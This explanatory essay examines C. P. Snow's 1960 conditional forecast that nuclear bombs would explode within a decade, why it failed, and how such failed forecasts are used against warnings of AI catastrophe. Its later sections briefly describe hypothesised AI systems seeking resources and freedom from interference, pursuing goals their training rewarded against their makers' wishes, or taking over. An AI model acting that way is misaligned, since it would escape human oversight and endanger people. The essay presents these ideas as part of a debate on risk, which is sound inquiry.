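# C. P. Snow's 1960 "certainty" that nuclear bombs would go off, and its use against warnings of AI catastrophe

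## What did C. P. Snow predict in 1960, and how did he argue for it?

On 27 December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the world faced a choice: restrict nuclear weapons, or see some of them go off within ten years. He called the second outcome a certainty. It did not happen, and critics of nuclear alarm have quoted him ever since as an example of a failed prediction. More recently, people have quoted him as a reason to discount those who warn of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale caused by advanced AI. Snow's forecast was more conditional than the quotation suggests, though he also had less support for it than he believed.

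Charles Percy Snow (1905–1980) took a Cambridge doctorate in 1930 with a thesis on the structure of simple molecules, and did research there before moving into administration and fiction. In the Second World War he organised scientists for the Ministry of Labour. Time's *Two Western Cultures* attributed his knighthood to that work, not to his novels. By 1959 he was a director of English Electric and an adviser to the Civil Service Commission. That year he gave his best-known lecture, "The Two Cultures", on the gulf between scientists and literary intellectuals. He had spent years interviewing and placing scientists, though he had never built weapons himself. In 1954 he wrote in The Spectator about atomic scientists who assumed that, within fifteen years at most, both halves of the world would have large numbers of bombs.

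By late 1960 that assumption had come true. By later counts, the United States held more than 18,000 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 1,600. Britain had its own bomb, and France had tested one in February. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva, but the talks were going badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1960) reported in January that the talks had reached another impasse, and that President Eisenhower no longer considered the United States bound by its voluntary moratorium. The Federation also noted that in the autumn the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said there could be no disarmament without China, which had no bomb yet. A large reactor under construction in Israel was discovered around the time of Snow's address. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for the presidency, had warned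 of ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear-capable countries by 1964.

### The either-or

Snow's address, which *Science* printed on 27 January 1961 as "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", is mostly about the ethics of research rather than bombs. Snow rejected the view that scientists produce knowledge and leave its use to others. He argued that wanting to find the truth is already a moral impulse, and that people who live by it acquire a duty to say what they know. He had held the premise for decades. Today in Science History's *Baron C.P. Snow Quotes* includes a line from his early novel *The Search*, that a deliberate false statement of fact is the most serious crime a scientist can commit. In the address he went further and said that a soldier's morality rests on obedience, whereas a scientist has to question and, if necessary, rebel. Snow thought scientists had to speak out about nuclear weapons,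 even though it would make them unpopular in their own countries, because they knew the danger more directly than any politician could.

He then described an "either-or". The "either" was an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests as a token. Snow admitted that this carried risks, which he thought no honest man would deny, and that the United States would not get the near-perfect security it was asking for.

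Snow's "or" began with the powers failing to agree on tests. The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would continue and speed up, and other countries would join in. Within six years at the most, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs. Within ten years at the most, "some of those bombs are going off". Snow said he was speaking as responsibly as he could, and he called this a certainty. He concluded that a sane man does not hesitate between a limited risk and a certain disaster.

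This is a conditional forecast, a prediction that something will happen if stated conditions hold, so events can test it only when they do. It is less clear how much of the sequence belongs to the condition. On a strict reading, the only condition is the failure to agree on tests, and Snow was predicting everything after it, including the faster race and the new nuclear states. On a more generous reading, the race and the spread of weapons are conditions too, and he was predicting only the last step. The grammar allows both, but the strict reading seems closer to what he meant. Snow dated the Chinese bomb, and people do not usually put a date on a mere supposition. He also made separate predictions about the spread of weapons. *Accidental War*, an essay of the early 1960s by Goldstein and Miller, cites him as predicting that twelve countries would be able to manufacture fissionable material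 by 1965. A country could be able to make the material without having a stock of bombs, so the two forecasts are compatible.

### What later writers made of the wording

Retellings of Snow's forecast tend to omit its conditions. The political scientist John Mueller gives the forecast twice in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), a book against what he regards as seventy years of excessive nuclear anxiety. In the body of the book he keeps the condition that the arms race should "continue and accelerate". In the preface he omits it, writing only that a "distinguished pundit" told the world in 1960 that several nuclear weapons would certainly go off within ten years. Both versions describe the predicted event fairly, since Snow spoke of some bombs exploding and used the word "certainty", which the psychologist Steven Pinker later quoted.

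There is weaker evidence that Snow used the better-known phrase "mathematical certainty". Much of its fame comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who recalled in his 2005 Nobel lecture that Snow had said on the front page of *The New York Times* that thermonuclear warfare within the decade was a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments. Schelling added that nobody at the time seemed to find this extravagant. The passage in *Science* that contains the forecast has neither "mathematical certainty" nor "thermonuclear warfare". Snow wrote there of "the certainty of statistical truth", and he was predicting that some bombs would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". A single warhead exploding by mistake on an airfield would have fulfilled that prediction, though it would not have been a war. Schelling also has Snow calling for deep cuts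 in weapons, whereas Snow called for a restriction that would start with tests.

The version in circulation is therefore a stronger prediction about what would happen than the printed one, and less specific about the conditions. It still represents Snow's confidence accurately, because he did say "certainty" and meant it literally.

### Where the certainty came from

Snow had reasoned similarly a few months earlier at a Dartmouth College symposium on conscience and medicine. In *Honorary Degree Assembly*, Snow (1960) took up the term "statistical morality", which he credited to the mathematician Warren Weaver. He said that in a closely connected world, people can perform innocent or even good acts that bring "the risks or indeed the certainty" of disease and death to strangers. His examples included air pollution, car manufacturing and nuclear tests. One test does very little harm, but enough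 of them raise the radiation in the atmosphere until a few children somewhere die of leukemia, though nobody will ever know which children.

In the address to the Association, Snow carried this pattern over from fallout to the weapons themselves. If enough states make enough bombs, some of the bombs will blow up, and the motives do not matter. He did not write the argument as a formula, but it has a standard one. Let *p* be the chance that a given weapon undergoes a nuclear detonation (an explosion with nuclear yield, as distinct from the blast of its conventional explosives alone) in a given year. The chance that it gets through the year without one is 1 − *p*. If the risks are independent, the chance that every weapon gets through every year is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself once for each weapon-year, a weapon-year being one weapon kept for one year. With *n* weapon-years, the chance of at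 least one detonation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

As long as *p* is above zero and stays put, this number creeps towards 1 as *n* grows. That much really is a statistical truth, and it is what gives Snow's argument its force. But it comes without a date. To get from "eventually" to "within ten years" one has to know how large *p* is. Take an invented arsenal of 10,000 weapons, about half the real stock of 1960, and keep it for ten years, which makes 100,000 weapon-years:

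| Yearly chance per weapon (*p*) | Expected number of detonations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | almost 100% |

A decade without a detonation is likely at the lowest of the three values of *p* and almost impossible at the highest, yet all three sound tiny, and without data it would be hard to say which is the most realistic. A 99% chance of a detonation within the decade, which is still short of certainty, requires *p* to be about 1 in 22,000. Snow gave no value or range for *p*, and there was no public body of work from which he could have taken one. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, had studied the risk of accidental detonation in 1958, but for official readers. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has tried to quantify the larger risk that deterrence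 fails, finds it surprising that analysts have only recently applied probabilistic risk analysis, the method that nuclear power engineers use, to nuclear deterrence.

The formula also assumes that the weapons' risks are independent, which Snow did not discuss. Ten thousand bombs share designs, handling rules and chains of command, so if one is safe, the others probably are too. Uncertainty about these shared features does not average out as the number of weapons grows. Suppose the common design is equally likely to be good, with *p* at 1 in 10 million, or bad, with *p* at 1 in 10,000. The average risk per weapon is then about 1 in 20,000, and using that average in the formula gives a chance of a detonation in the decade above 99%. The right answer is about 50%, because if the design is good, the whole arsenal will almost certainly get through the decade without a detonation.

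Folly and madness raise a further difficulty. The risk that a government decides to use its bombs depends more on the government and its crises than on the number of warheads, and there are far fewer governments than warheads. Ten nuclear states over ten years make only 100 state-years, so each state would have to run a risk of about 4.5% every year for the overall chance to reach 99%. That may have looked plausible in 1960, but it is a judgement about politics and can't be derived from the law of large numbers.

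Snow's prediction lacked the kind of evidence available for fallout. A nuclear test exposes millions of people, and researchers can at least try to estimate the harm per dose from people who have already received one. At Dartmouth in the autumn, Snow said that the scientist must give an upper and a lower limit and admit that "between the two we have to guess". He also warned that anyone who departs from strict honesty, even to warn people, will do more harm than good in the long run. In December he gave no limits. By his own standard of honesty, he should have said that the risk was serious and that nobody knew its size.

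### The objections of the early 1960s

Snow's claim of certainty in the address made it unnecessary to weigh the two courses, since one was sure to lead to disaster. If the chance of disaster is instead 10%, or 50%, both courses are gambles, and one has to compare the likelihood and harm of Soviet cheating with the likelihood and harm of an explosion. One also has to ask whether there are other courses. Snow's either-or was weakest on this point, because a country can keep its weapons and work on lowering *p*.

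Many strategists of the time had something like this in mind. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published three months before the address, opened with the remark that "accidental war should not be left to novelists". The remark fits Snow, himself a novelist, rather well, but it cannot have been about his speech. An editorial note above the magazine reprint of the essay granted that the dangers of accident, false alarm and mischief were "very real", and recommended deterrent forces as the best insurance against them. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that accidents lead to war only through the decisions leaders take in response, and that leaders whose forces can survive a first blow can wait to find out what has happened. This is a good reply to someone who predicts war. It has less force against Snow's literal claim that bombs would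 go off, because an accidental explosion would fulfil that prediction whatever leaders decided next.

Herman Kahn, whose *On Thermonuclear War* appeared in 1960, warned around the same time that without more serious thought about strategy the world would not reach the year 2000, and "maybe not even the year 1965", without a cataclysm. Mueller prints this beside Snow's forecast as another example of alarm. Both men thought the danger was acute and made their forecasts conditional, but Kahn wanted better planning and civil defence, while Snow wanted a treaty. Their disagreement suggests that the statistics did not settle which policy to adopt.

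Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician by training who had made his name at RAND, questioned the authority behind such forecasts. In "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1963, he argued that choices about nuclear policy depend on military, political and economic questions, which eminence in physics does not qualify anyone to answer. His argument applies directly to Snow's claim that scientists knew the danger better than politicians did. Physicists know how a bomb works, and perhaps how easily another country could build one, but their training doesn't teach them how often a crew will mishandle a bomb or a government will act rashly. Wohlstetter was no optimist himself. A few years earlier, as Mueller recounts, he had called the deterrence of general war over the next decade "hard at best", and he added only at the end of the Cold War that he had never thought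 such a war very likely.

Snow let the address stand when he reprinted it in 1971 in *Public Affairs*, a collection of his lectures, just after the ten years had run out. The New York Review of Books's reviewer did not discuss the forecast but doubted that political events could be predicted in this way. Demographers can project a population, the review argued, because the causes are relatively few and simple, whereas political events are like waves breaking on rocks, each with countless small causes behind its path. On that view, Snow's kind of statistics might predict accidents with hardware, given enough records, but not folly or madness. By then Snow's own fears had shifted to overpopulation and famine.

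## Did the forecast fail?

The ten years ran out in December 1970. Governments had set off hundreds of bombs in tests, but none had gone off in the sense Snow meant, so his forecast failed as a certainty. His defenders can argue that it was never properly tested, because governments agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and far fewer countries acquired the bomb than he expected. This argument is only partly convincing, because his statistical case depended above all on a very large number of weapons, and that many existed throughout the decade.

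### The arms race

Snow expected the race between the United States and the Soviet Union to continue and accelerate. It certainly continued. Wikipedia's *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* gives these estimates of warheads:

| | 1955 | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,422 | 18,638 | 31,149 | 26,008 |
| Soviet Union | 200 | 1,605 | 6,129 | 11,643 |
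| Both | 2,622 | 20,243 | 37,278 | 37,651 |

Whether the arms race accelerated is more doubtful. The United States and the Soviet Union together added about 17,600 warheads in the five years before 1960, about 17,000 in the next five, and fewer than 400 in the five after that. The Soviet build-up did speed up, but the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency 2024* (2024). The American stockpile's total explosive power had peaked even earlier, around 1960, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (1993). Few people outside government could have known that. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller put the world's stockpile at 70,000 megatons and thought it was almost doubling every year.

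Snow's argument depends more on the size of the arsenals than on their rate of growth. Linear interpolation between the figures in the table gives roughly 330,000 weapon-years for the two countries from 1960 to 1970. Over that many weapon-years, an independent yearly risk of only 1 in 72,000 per weapon would have made at least one detonation 99% likely. The forecast therefore can't be excused on the grounds that there were too few bombs.

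### The agreement on tests

Snow's forecast depended on the powers failing to agree on nuclear tests, and for two and a half years after his address they reached no agreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

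The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the negotiators could not agree on how to detect them. According to the National Academies, the American delegation reported during the earlier talks that a country could cheat by testing in a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. The Soviet delegation saw this as an attempt to prevent agreement, and American opponents of a ban seized on it. France and China did not sign the treaty, which did not limit how many weapons a country could own.

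The 1963 test ban seems too small a step to void Snow's forecast, even though his condition, read literally, lapsed that year. For Snow a test agreement was just the start, and the first Soviet-American limits on missiles came only in 1972. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, supported the treaty in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), but wrote that in itself it "does no more than moderate the continuing arms race". They reckoned that a country wanting a more effective missile force would gain more from accuracy, reliability or numbers than from further tests. If they were right, the treaty took little from the military and hardly reduced the danger Snow had described.

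### The spread of weapons

Snow predicted that "China and several other states" would have a stock of bombs within six years at the most. He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. Its stock was small. Wikipedia's estimates are 5 warheads in 1965 and 75 in 1970, though Time reported in 1967 that China had as many as 80, in various stages of development. France had tested a bomb before Snow spoke, and *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) dates French warhead production from 1964. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though historians commonly date its first usable devices to about 1967. By the end of 1966 there were two new nuclear arsenals and perhaps a third on the way, fewer than Snow had predicted.

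The address suggests that Snow went wrong by assuming that countries able to build nuclear bombs would decide to do so. In the extracts printed by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he says that scientists know, with the certainty of "engineering truth", what a state needs to equip itself with bombs. He adds that it would take a dozen or more states perhaps six years, perhaps less. That estimate applies only to countries that decide to build them. The same assumption was common in the press. Shortly before the Chinese test, Time named thirteen countries that could build a bomb, among them Italy, Sweden, Japan and Mexico, and put the cost at $500 million. None of the thirteen had one by 1970, and only India has built one since.

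The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. That was too late to explain why so few countries had nuclear weapons by 1966, though it probably helped to keep the number down afterwards. Mueller (2018) argues in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* that few countries got the bomb because it is difficult and expensive to get, and having it provokes other countries. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan probably mattered too.

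This shortfall is the best defence of Snow's forecast, because he had said that bombs would blow up if "enough different states" made them. Counting from the dates above, the nuclear states of the 1960s had the bomb for fewer than 50 state-years in total during the decade. For a 99% chance of a detonation through folly or madness, each state would have had to run a risk of about 9% a year. The decade was therefore a severe test of his claim about accidents, more so than of his claim about governments. But his wording suggests that the spread of weapons was part of the prediction, not a condition of it. If so, the shortfall is a second mistake and doesn't excuse the first.

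### Palomares and Thule

Some American nuclear bombs did blow up during the decade, but without a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in southern Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering plutonium over the village and its fields. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off and again scattered plutonium.

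In a bomb of this kind, conventional explosives have to squeeze the nuclear core evenly, from all sides at once. A crash or a fire tends to set them off at a single point, so the blast breaks up the core instead of compressing it. American designers wanted to ensure that a detonation starting at any one point would produce practically no nuclear yield.

The two crashes show that Snow was right to expect accidents with armed bombers, but he did not allow for bomb designs that could survive such accidents without a nuclear explosion. His prediction could still be defended as literally true, since some bombs did blow up by accident. But his case for a treaty needed a disaster bad enough to outweigh the risk of Soviet cheating, and the contamination of farmland in Spain, though serious, was not bad enough.

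### Did the warning defeat itself?

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that turns out false because people acted on it. If Snow's was one, it would be unreasonable to fault him for predicting explosions that didn't happen within the decade. Showing that it was one requires evidence that warnings like his led governments to act, and that those actions kept the bombs from going off.

Scientists had some influence on the test ban. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts how the chemist Linus Pauling spent years writing, organising petitions and joining protests against the bomb, and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified American documents on the negotiations, lists world opinion among the concerns behind the American position. Scientists also had access to the new president, Kennedy. The FAS newsletter that printed the extracts from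 Snow also reported that Kennedy had chosen Wiesner, an FAS member, as his adviser. Engineering and Science's *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961) lists both Wiesner and Snow among that year's lecturers in a Caltech programme that dealt largely with arms control.

None of this shows that Snow's warning made a difference. Wiesner had published on arms control before Snow spoke, and much of the public campaign concerned fallout, not bombs going off by accident. The treaty's main idea also predated the address by twenty months. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Britain and the United States had proposed a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests in April 1959. Governments had other motives too, and the National Security Archive lists pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet programme and the fear of more nuclear states among them. In 1958, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What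 are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quoted some State Department officials who thought a ban would suit Moscow because it would stigmatise nuclear weapons and help to keep West Germany and China from getting them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both sides another reason to agree. A ban on atmospheric tests also would not prevent a bomb from exploding in a crashed aircraft.

Work on weapon safety is a more promising case, because it bears directly on accidents, but it had also begun before Snow spoke. FAS's *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1955 Army report and a 1957 report from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, on what probability of an accidental explosion the country should accept. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and came back alarmed at how little control American troops had over the American bombs there. Kennedy ordered coded locks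 for those bombs in 1962. The Air Force stopped its routine airborne alert flights with nuclear bombs after the Thule crash. In these cases officials were responding to their own studies, an inspection and an accident, and I know of nothing that ties their decisions to Snow.

A weaker version of the defence holds. People who worried about accidents made them less dangerous, and some of those people were scientists who shared Snow's fears. Even Mueller grants that "a healthy appreciation of the dangers" eventually led to better practice in strategy and safety. This is a good reason to warn people, but it does little to justify Snow's certainty that bombs would go off.

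### Why no bomb went off

Safe design and careful handling can explain why no accident produced a nuclear yield, but not why no government used a bomb on purpose. There are three main explanations for that.

The standard explanation is deterrence, meaning that neither superpower attacked because the other could have hit back. In 1961 *Scorpions in a Bottle* reported that missiles in submarines and concrete silos would reduce both the danger of surprise attack and the need to respond quickly to an accidental strike. This would have lowered the risk of war by folly as well as by calculation. But deterrence explains less well why the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none.

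In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the Nobel lecture that made Snow's forecast famous, Schelling (2005) gave a taboo much of the credit for nuclear weapons not being used since 1945. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was already complaining in 1953 that a taboo stood in the way of using the bomb. In 1964 President Johnson cited "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use as something to preserve, and Schelling thought that each further year added to the inhibition. His best evidence is that the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing in the 1960s while officially denying that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. The aircraft would have been useless if the denial were true. But the taboo's own effect is hard to judge, because there may have been few occasions when a nuclear weapon was worth using. Mueller points out that conventional weapons can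 destroy most targets just as well.

Mueller argues that the major powers avoided another great war because they did not want one, and that the Second World War was enough to convince them of this without the bomb. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that the Warsaw Pact's records contained only plans for a war started by NATO. He also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who never believed that Soviet leaders saw any advantage in overrunning Western Europe. This is good evidence against a planned Soviet attack, but weaker evidence against an unplanned war, and Snow was worried about accident, folly and madness. Mueller also objects that the case for deterrence rests on a guess about a world without nuclear weapons, but so does his claim that such a world would have stayed at peace.

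How badly Snow was wrong depends on which explanation is right. If Mueller is right, the risk of deliberate use was small throughout, and Snow overestimated it. If deterrence, the taboo or safety work kept the bombs from going off, the danger may have been as large as he feared, and his mistake was to think that only a treaty could contain it. William Schwartz and Charles Derber argue in *The Nuclear Seduction* that the arms race has had little to do with the risk of nuclear war since at least the mid-1960s. On that view, Snow was wrong to expect that adding bombs would by itself bring war closer, however dangerous the quarrels between the states that owned them.

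## How is the failed forecast used against warnings of AI catastrophe?

Pinker (2018) quotes Snow on page 309 of *Enlightenment Now*, in a chapter on existential threats where he also dismisses the danger from AI. He never says that Snow's mistake bears on AI, but a reader can easily conclude that it does. Other writers openly use failed forecasts against warnings about AI, usually with examples other than Snow's.

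### The quotation in context

Pinker probably found Snow's forecast through Mueller, who quotes it on page 57 of *Atomic Obsession* and adds, "None did, as it happened." Mueller read a draft of Pinker's book, and Pinker's endnotes credit an earlier book by Mueller for the quotations from Albert Einstein, Kahn and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau. But for Snow, Pinker cites *Science* directly, and he quotes more of Snow's words than Mueller does, including the remark about speaking responsibly. He seems to have gone back to the original, so it is odd that he left out Snow's condition.

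The quotation comes in a section that calls nuclear war a real threat, in contrast to others that Pinker thinks fanciful (p. 307). His complaint is about tactics. Physical scientists, he writes, tend to believe that the way to mobilise the public is to frighten it, and he offers six forecasts as examples of where this leads (pp. 309–310):

| Forecaster | Year | Deadline | Condition | Confidence |
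|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 1950 | None | No world government | Self-destruction is "impending" |
| Herman Kahn | 1960 | 2000, maybe 1965 | No more serious thought about strategy | "Firm belief" |
| C. P. Snow | 1960 | Ten years | Omitted by Pinker | "Certainty" |
| Joseph Weizenbaum | 1976 | 2000 | None | "Completely certain" |
| Hans Morgenthau | 1979 | None | None | Nothing can prevent it |
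| Jonathan Schell | 1982 | "Soon" | No nuclear disarmament | Hard to doubt |

Only Weizenbaum's forecast has a firm deadline and no conditions. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote an early chatbot and later became a critic of AI, told new graduate students at Harvard that they would all be dead by 2000. The endnote gives no printed source for this. Pinker began his doctorate at Harvard the year Weizenbaum said this, so he may have been in the audience.

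Discussing nuclear terrorism two pages later, Pinker grants that someone who gives only a probability isn't proved wrong if the event doesn't happen. But he says Mueller has collected more than seventy false predictions, and he thinks so many errors suggest that forecasters are "biased toward scaring people" (p. 311).

### The case against AI catastrophe

Pinker discusses AI on pages 296–300, before he gets to Snow, and his argument there doesn't depend on the nuclear forecasts. When he adapted the chapter for a newspaper, he kept the argument about AI and left Snow out.

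Pinker relies instead on a comparison with the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, and computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would mistake the year for 1900 and crash, bringing down banks and power stations. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. The repairers took the credit, but Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses had done nothing to prepare and had no trouble either (p. 294). This is better evidence about whether the precautions were needed than anyone has for Snow's forecast, because no one can observe a world that kept its bombs and skipped the safety work. It is still imperfect, since some of the unprepared probably depended less on computers or used software that their suppliers had already fixed.

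Y2K is a poor guide to AI, however, because it was a known fault with a known date, and a programmer could find it by reading the code. Engineers can't find out what a large neural network will do by reading its code, and there is no date after which everybody will be able to see that the danger has passed. Pinker says only that Y2K shows how prone people are to technological panics, not that every warning is a false alarm.

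His direct arguments matter more. The first is that intelligence is not the same as ambition. Humans like to dominate because natural selection made them competitive, and an AI system that people design need not share the trait. Most researchers who fear AI catastrophe would agree, but they worry that a capable system might seek money, computing power and freedom from interference even without a drive to dominate, because these are useful for almost any goal.

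Pinker also denies that intelligence is a magic power that can solve any problem. He argues that knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world, one field at a time. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI that designed a faster chip would still need factories, energy and materials to make it. This is a good objection to warnings of an overnight takeover, but it is weaker against warnings of a slower one in which people build the factories themselves because doing so is profitable.

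The best-known part of Pinker's case concerns systems that follow an instruction too literally, such as one that turns the world into paper clips because somebody asked for paper clips. He calls such stories self-refuting (p. 299) because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't grasp what a request means. The usual reply is that a system might fully understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else that its training happened to reward.

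Pinker adds that most AI experts are not worried about any of this, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. In an endnote, he cites a 2014 poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and says that "just 8 percent" of the most-cited AI researchers feared an existential catastrophe. The 8% is actually the average probability that this group gave to such an outcome if machines reach human level, not the share of researchers who were worried. In the same endnote, he lists the AI researcher Stuart Russell among the public sceptics, although in 2014 Russell wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking warning people not to dismiss the danger.

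### From nuclear forecasts to AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests heavily in AI, comes close to arguing from past false alarms in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each caused a moral panic, he writes, and the fear of AI is another. He admits that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. With nuclear forecasts in place of moral panics, the argument runs as follows:

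1. Experts have often predicted nuclear disaster with confidence, and they were wrong.
2. They were wrong because people who forecast disaster are biased towards alarm.
3. People who warn of AI catastrophe have the same bias.
4. Their warnings therefore deserve little weight.

Experts have been wrong about nuclear disaster, but the collection behind the figure of seventy is weak evidence of how often. *Terror predictions* (Mueller 2012) contains statements made between 1974 and 2011, all about terrorism. It does not include Snow's forecast or any forecast of war between states. Some of the statements are not warnings. In October 2001 two senators joked that Osama bin Laden would be dead by Halloween, and in 2004 a writer suggested that al-Qaeda might already have taken its best shot. At least one prediction came true. President Clinton reportedly put the chance of a chemical or biological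 attack on the United States within ten years at 100%, and in 2001 anthrax sent through the post killed five people.

Many of the real alarms were also about the same event, a second major attack by al-Qaeda in the years after 2001. When it didn't come, dozens of forecasts failed together, which is closer to one failure than to dozens.

A larger problem is that a list of failures can't give a failure rate. To calculate one, a researcher would have to collect warnings before knowing how they turned out, and include the ones that proved right, such as the early warnings about asbestos. On page 307, Pinker lists "falsely predicted pandemics", among them SARS, bird flu and swine flu. Two years after his book came out, Covid-19 was killing millions of people. Pinker had not said that pandemics were impossible, and he had called for better public health networks to contain them. But anyone who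 used his list to discount the next warning would have made a bad mistake.

The claim that forecasters of disaster are biased is plausible. Mueller, in *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism*, quotes Michael Sheehan, a former New York counterterrorism official, as saying that it is always safer to predict the worst because people rarely hold exaggerators to account. Pinker adds that those who spread fear seem serious, while calmer people seem naive. But bias may not explain Snow's mistake. His argument about probabilities was bad, and someone who didn't want to frighten anybody could have made it too.

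Whether people who warn about AI have the same incentives is less clear. An official who fails to predict an attack may lose his job. An AI company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation, though it may also hope to impress investors with the product's power. Even if there is a bias, its size matters. If a forecaster who habitually exaggerates tenfold says 10%, the corrected figure is 1%, which is still high for human extinction. Pinker himself calls a 1% annual probability of nuclear war unacceptable, because it leaves less than a 37% chance of getting through a century without one (p. 313).

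The argument also depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new one is. The outlook is good if AI belongs with the failed prophecies of nuclear war, but bad if it belongs with encounters between humans and less intelligent species. Pinker mentions the comparison with other species on page 296 and rejects it because he thinks it confuses intelligence with the urge to dominate. A third class, warnings of human extinction, can't include any that came true, since nobody would be left to record them.

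Nuclear war is not an especially close match for an AI catastrophe, because governments controlled their bombs and mostly did not want to use them, whereas the fear about AI is that its makers will lose control of it. Snow's fear of accidents is closer, but weapon designers understood how a bomb explodes and used that knowledge to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash. AI developers do not understand their systems nearly as well, so the good record of nuclear safety may not carry over to AI, though this doesn't show that AI will go wrong.

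### Certainty and modest probabilities

Snow's failure counts heavily against people who are as certain as he was, and hardly at all against people who give a small probability. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a probability *q* and a sceptic gives it 1%. If the event doesn't happen, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the sceptic's figure is the right one by

0.99 / (1 − *q*).

| Forecaster's probability (*q*) | The sceptic's odds grow by a factor of |
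|---|---|
| 99% | 99 |
| 29% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 1.04 |

The top row is roughly Snow's position. The middle row comes from a 2005 survey in Mueller's collection, in which 85 arms experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29% on average. Mueller lists it with statements of near-certainty, although those experts thought a decade without an attack was most likely. The bottom row is close to what many AI researchers say. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to a question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These figures may be no better than guesses, but Snow's mistake doesn't show that they are too high.

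Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much closer to Snow. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anybody uses anything like present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. They write that developers grow such systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and that training can produce strange drives that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such drives, they argue, would take the resources that people need to live, and nobody would get a second try. Like Snow, they present a choice between an international agreement and disaster, and they are nearly certain that disaster will follow without an agreement.

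Unlike Snow, they don't set a date. This is wiser, since Snow had no basis for his ten years, but it makes their forecast harder to test, because years without a catastrophe don't count against it as long as nobody has built a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is open to the same doubt as Snow's. If an argument has five steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 59% likely. They would answer that their argument doesn't depend on a single chain of steps, because many routes lead to catastrophe. One can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. But the explosion Snow predicted could also have happened in several ways, and a safe design shared by thousands of bombs prevented many kinds of accident at once. A training method that reliably gave AI systems harmless aims would likewise close off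 most routes to AI catastrophe. Nobody has shown that such a method exists or that it is impossible, so near-certainty seems too strong for now.

### The cost of false alarms

Pinker argues that heeding a warning that is probably false can do harm, even as a precaution (pp. 291–292). He writes that fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that people can worry about only so much, so exotic dangers may distract them from climate change and nuclear war. Worst of all, people may give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

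The missile gap and Iraq were false alarms about an enemy, and governments responded by arming or attacking. The nearest equivalent in AI is the fear that a rival country will build a powerful system first, which is a reason to hurry, whereas fear of the technology itself is a reason to slow down. If that second fear is mistaken, slowing down would delay medicines, reduce incomes, and perhaps give too much power to whoever enforces the delay. These harms are serious, but people can recover from most of them.

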